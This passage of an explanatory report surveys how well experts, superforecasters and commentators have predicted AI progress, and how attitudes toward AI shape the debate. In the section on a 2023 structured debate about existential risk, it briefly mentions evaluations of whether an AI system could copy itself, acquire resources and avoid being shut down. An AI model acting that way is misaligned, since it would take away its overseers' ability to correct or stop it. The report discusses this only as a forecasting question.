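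The panel had also raised its expectations of AI's importance. The institute uses a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the Industrial Revolution a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These answers won't be scored, because the institute considers the question too subjective to resolve. The superforecasters had moved closer to the experts on this question, and on METR's measure they had moved past them, with the median superforecaster expecting AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert.

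The 2025 LEAP report wrongly presents 23 percent as the probability that AI progress will be "rapid" by 2030, meaning that AI can surpass the best human workers. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s...* (2025), points out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 25 percent while thinking there was no chance of a majority for "rapid". The criticism doesn't apply to the Millennium Prize question, which asked for probabilities directly.

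### Where forecasters were too slow and where too fast

The *State of AI Report* has the longest published record, having ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next year. By 2026 its team had graded 69 of them, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right predictions.

These figures are difficult to compare with the other studies. The predictions have no probabilities, so they can't be given Brier scores, and whether getting half right is impressive depends on how likely they were to come true. The team says most were long shots. It also chooses its own questions and grades its own answers, though it publishes a reason for every grade. The grading matters most for the predictions made in 2025. Two were right, five partly right and three wrong, so the success rate is 20 percent if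 the partial successes count as failures and 45 percent if they get half credit.

Among predictions made up to 2024, and with half credit, the State of AI Report scored 75 percent on what the AI industry would do and 63 percent on research. It scored 38 percent on investment and 38 percent on geopolitics, but each of those categories had only four predictions. Many of the misses were events that happened late or not at all, such as mergers between chip companies. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

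Forecasters have usually predicted changes too early when those changes depended on physical equipment, negotiations or public opinion, and not just on better algorithms. The 2016 researchers expected too much of robots, the tournament's participants expected too much of carbon capture, and AI Digest's respondents expected voters to worry about technology much sooner than they did.

Forecasts have usually underestimated growth in things that can multiply within a year or two, such as test scores after a new training method, spending on training, and revenue. Revenue can grow this quickly because a company can sell a better model over the internet to millions of customers at once, without waiting for each of them to install new machinery. Forecasts overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but its record was already above 70 percent, so the score had little room left to multiply.

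Forecasts of AI's abilities were least accurate in 2021 and 2022. Since then, people who follow the field closely have made smaller errors when forecasting only a year ahead, but the LEAP results suggest that a broader panel of experts still underestimates progress. Extending the trend is a sensible starting point, since it beat most individual forecasters in the tournament and would have helped with Cybench. It would not have helped with MATH in 2021, when the model-size trend reported by Hendrycks and colleagues implied that no affordable model would reach 40 percent.

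## How attitudes to AI divide the debate

Most respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey were worried about very powerful AI. They still expected AI to improve, and as a group they forecast that year's benchmark scores fairly well.

What AI can do now, what it will be able to do, and whether it is good for the world are separate questions. A teacher may find that a chatbot marks essays well, doubt that it will get much better, and wish nobody had invented it. A safety researcher may find the same chatbot unreliable, expect its successors to outdo people at everything within ten years, and be terrified. In public arguments, though, people often assume that someone who reports a model's failure is against AI, and that someone who expects rapid progress is a fan.

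Polls suggest that most people's views are more mixed. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited. But *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported a poll from that May in which 65 percent had used a language model in the past week. Those two figures add up to 117 percent, so if both are right, at least 17 percent of adults are weekly users who are more concerned than excited. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users, also found that hope and alarm tended to coexist in the same person. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) called AI "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

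### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Specialists also misjudge each other's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked researchers in language processing whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The analysis covers 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those eligible.

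One statement was that scaling up existing techniques with whatever data and computing power might exist this century would solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17 percent agreed, but respondents had predicted, on average, that 47 percent would. A researcher who doubted that scaling was enough could easily have thought that half the field disagreed, when a large majority shared the doubt.

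Respondents could reject that statement and still take language models seriously. A narrow majority thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, and respondents were divided almost equally on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. Large majorities thought their field had been good for the world, but a substantial minority found it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war.

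The sample was not very representative. Americans made up 58 percent of it but only 35 percent of the field's main association, and the organisers recruited partly through Twitter and their own contacts. If people enthusiastic about scaling were less likely to answer, some of the gap between 17 and 47 percent comes from who responded. The survey can't show who was right, because the statement covers the whole century.

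### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. In one set, respondents said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

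The staff and the public agreed about the present, except on how much time AI saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff may be better at using AI, have more suitable tasks, or overestimate the savings. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result was economic growth in 2030 of 17.1 percent for the staff and 5.4 percent for the public. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference.

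The 39 percent figure also leaves out people who said they didn't know. They made up 12 to 21 percent of the public, depending on the question, while the staff weren't offered that option. If 15 percent gave that answer to the Nobel question, about 33 percent of everyone asked expected a discovery by 2030. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the figure rose from 39 to 44 percent.

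Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. They point out that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. This is good evidence that the staff don't have a different theory of the labour market. But it does not show that experience explains the gap in expectations, since people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and its staff have a financial interest in its success. Nobody will be able to score the 2030 forecasts for several years.

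### A structured debate about danger

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the persuasion tournament a year earlier, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI threatens humanity. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the unworried ones were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks discussing their reasons and trying to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

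By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90 percent, so they disagreed mostly about what would happen once such machines existed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

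The participants had trouble finding a near-term test that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The study had few participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is, but it does show that a person can be almost certain that machines will surpass people and still think extinction very unlikely.

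### Whether feelings distort judgement

These surveys show at most that some attitudes and expectations go together, not that liking or disliking AI makes people misjudge what it can do. Stanford HAI (2026), for example, reports that 73 percent of AI experts and 23 percent of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. The experts know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic found that people who used AI daily were less worried about job losses. Using AI may have reassured them, or worried people may have avoided it.

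How well AI works for people can also shape how they feel about it. Someone who gets several wrong answers from a chatbot may come to dislike it, and someone who gets a correct diagnosis from one after years of searching may become enthusiastic about it. Their opinions of AI's ability would then match their feelings, even though the feelings did not cause the opinions.

The best reason to suspect a causal effect comes from research on other technologies. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology had large benefits often came to think it less risky, although they had read nothing about risk. Something similar could easily happen with AI, but the experiment measured judgements of risk and benefit, not of what a machine can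 do.

People misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the typical answer for March 2026 was that the value had doubled. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. These findings don't show that the programmers' feelings about AI caused their error.

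To test directly whether sentiment affects predictions about AI, researchers could randomly give some people stories about good that AI has done and others stories about harm, with no information in either set about how capable AI is. Everyone would then predict how well a current model would do on the same list of tasks. If the two groups made different errors, sentiment would be the likely cause.

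### "Stochastic parrots"

Some phrases have come to signal which side a person is on. One is "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper was about harm, including the energy used in training and the prejudices that models pick up from the web, so the phrase expressed both a claim about how models work and doubt about whether people should keep building bigger ones.

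On the day Levent Alpöge released his proof, Scott Aaronson published a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He bet that the proof would stand and marvelled at "this age of wonders and terrors". The title was a joke at the expense of people who still used the phrase "stochastic parrots". He soon added an update about readers who were indignant that he had used such a demeaning term for models that had just proved the hypothesis. Those readers had inferred from two words that he held the opposite of his actual view. This is one anecdote, and he did not count the readers who missed the joke.

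Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that researchers have long said that programs "learn", "read" and "predict" without meaning that the programs think, but other people may take the words to mean that. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model does and still argue over whether it "reasons".

### The anger of believers

In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), the essayist Freddie deBoer complained that people who expect AI to transform the world get angry with anyone who doubts it. One of his targets was Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who had criticised the writer Jia Tolentino for saying she did not use language models. Another was an article by Scott Alexander about choosing embryos for desirable traits. DeBoer admired its patience and technical care, but thought Alexander had scrutinised its small claims far more than the enormous one near the end, that by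 2070 people might no longer grow old and get diabetes.

That criticism is fair even if Alexander turns out to be right. DeBoer's explanation of the anger is weaker. He thinks believers want AI to rescue them from dull jobs, illness and death, and he compares them to religious movements that expected the end of the world. But he gives examples without showing how common this attitude is, and people can hope for something that is also likely to happen. He also guessed that Mounk was defensive because Mounk relied on AI for his own writing. Mounk denied this, and deBoer accepted the denial and added a correction.

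DeBoer defended the "stochastic parrot" description as a true account of how models work, and wrote, "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do." On that view, no achievement by a model could count against the description. But he also cited ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1978 games console as evidence that language models can't reason. If a lost chess game is evidence about reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence.

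His demand to be shown a changed world is more useful, because it is a good test of the claim that AI has already transformed daily life. He wrote that cars had visibly remade the United States within 25 years of becoming a mass product, and that anyone on a hill at night could see that a town had electric light. However, ChatGPT was less than three years old when he wrote, and 25 years from its release would be about 2047.

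DeBoer also described a future in which AI disappoints. In it, more computing power stops helping, companies adopt AI slowly, lawsuits and regulation get in the way, and language models end up as useful but ordinary software that cannot reason robustly. He called the scenario plausible but not certain, and asked why it should offend anyone. The part about reasoning already looks wrong. His forecasts about lawsuits and public distaste don't depend on it and could still come true.

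### Luu's review of Zitron

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In a November 2024 talk, for instance, Zitron had said that Meta was a dying company and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Revenue at all three grew by at least 14 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron had also said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired. Gemini had reached 750 million users by the deadline.

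Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about "roughly everything" and that his reasoning was just as poor. For his claim about Meta, Zitron had relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed its products growing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue skipped some days and counted others twice.

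The review is more convincing about these cases than about Zitron's overall success rate. Luu got the idea from a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. ChatGPT misread some of the posts, and Luu discarded those readings. Nobody else scored the predictions independently, and Luu says his post almost certainly contains errors. He has corrected at least one, about which version of GPT a prediction referred to.

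He also left out predictions that were undated, impossible to disprove or almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu reasonably thought this deserved no credit, because OpenAI already expected to lose money and had few other options. But such choices can change a score substantially. If a critic makes ten bold predictions that fail and ten safe ones that succeed, the success rate is zero when only the bold ones are counted and 50 percent when all twenty are.

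Luu treats some of Zitron's statements as claims of at least 99.9999 percent certainty. Zitron gave no such number, and saying that somebody should be fired is partly rhetorical. Even so, he was often wrong, while readers who take that language seriously would expect him to be wrong very rarely.

The claims that fit the evidence worst were about the present. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were basically the same as a year earlier, although he later admitted limited improvement. Some of his defenders say that he is early, not wrong. That may prove true of his warning that AI companies will run out of money, but it can't apply to his claim that models had not improved. Luu adds that the two claims are separate, since the models would still exist if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt.

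In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron explained why he thinks people dislike his work. He wrote that he is emotionally honest and has thought through every point, and that thorough work frustrates people who don't do any. He wrote the comment before the review was published, and it doesn't address any of the review's examples. In another post, Zitron said that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful. Luu found relatively few dated predictions after that, and the lack of dates made Zitron's later predictions harder to score.

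### What each side gains

Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to become popular is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt". A commentator who does so gets more attention, and may then find it hard to change his mind without losing his audience. The same incentive affects optimists. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, and found that only 7 percent were right. Cautious writing about AI can also attract readers. Luu's example is Simon Willison, who has one of the largest audiences among programmers.

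Companies have more money at stake. An impressive claim can attract customers, investors and staff, and outsiders often can't check it. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questions Google's claim that they did, and argues for independent evaluation. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the sales pitch back to the 1950s, when, in her view, John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the term "artificial intelligence" partly to appeal to funders. She argues that the term still makes unrelated technologies look like one powerful thing. Researchers can underclaim, but they can also exaggerate, as *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) complains.

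A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but poor evidence that it is false. Anthropic had a lot to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders could check the proof without deciding whether they trusted the company. Claims about how useful AI will be to a hospital are much harder to check, so the speaker's interests deserve more weight.

### Taking both AI and its obstacles seriously

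*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts the debate on two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the obstacles that delay its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. The paper places people who expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles in the top left. This group includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the forecast but dread it. People in the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

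Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the top right. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a critic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds a drug. They think the critic is right but should also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

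Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that a technology can be "normal" and still transform society, as electricity did. This view is not a compromise between the others. That September, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. People who expect AI to do that soon usually think a sufficiently capable machine would get around the obstacles.

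The chart is also little help in judging whether AI is good, which is what many critics care about most. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject a different middle ground, in which people acknowledge the technology's harms but defend its responsible use. They object to the companies and governments behind the systems, so faster clinical trials would not answer their objection. They have also noticed that when they criticise the technology, its users often feel accused of being bad people. Like Aaronson's readers, these users hear a judgement the speaker did not intend.

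Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also have a stake in the debate, since they published the chart to announce a new research organisation, STABL, and placed STABL in the quadrant they say others have neglected. But part of their view can be tested. They think AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, that will be evidence against the gap they describe, though hospitals might still take years to change how they work.
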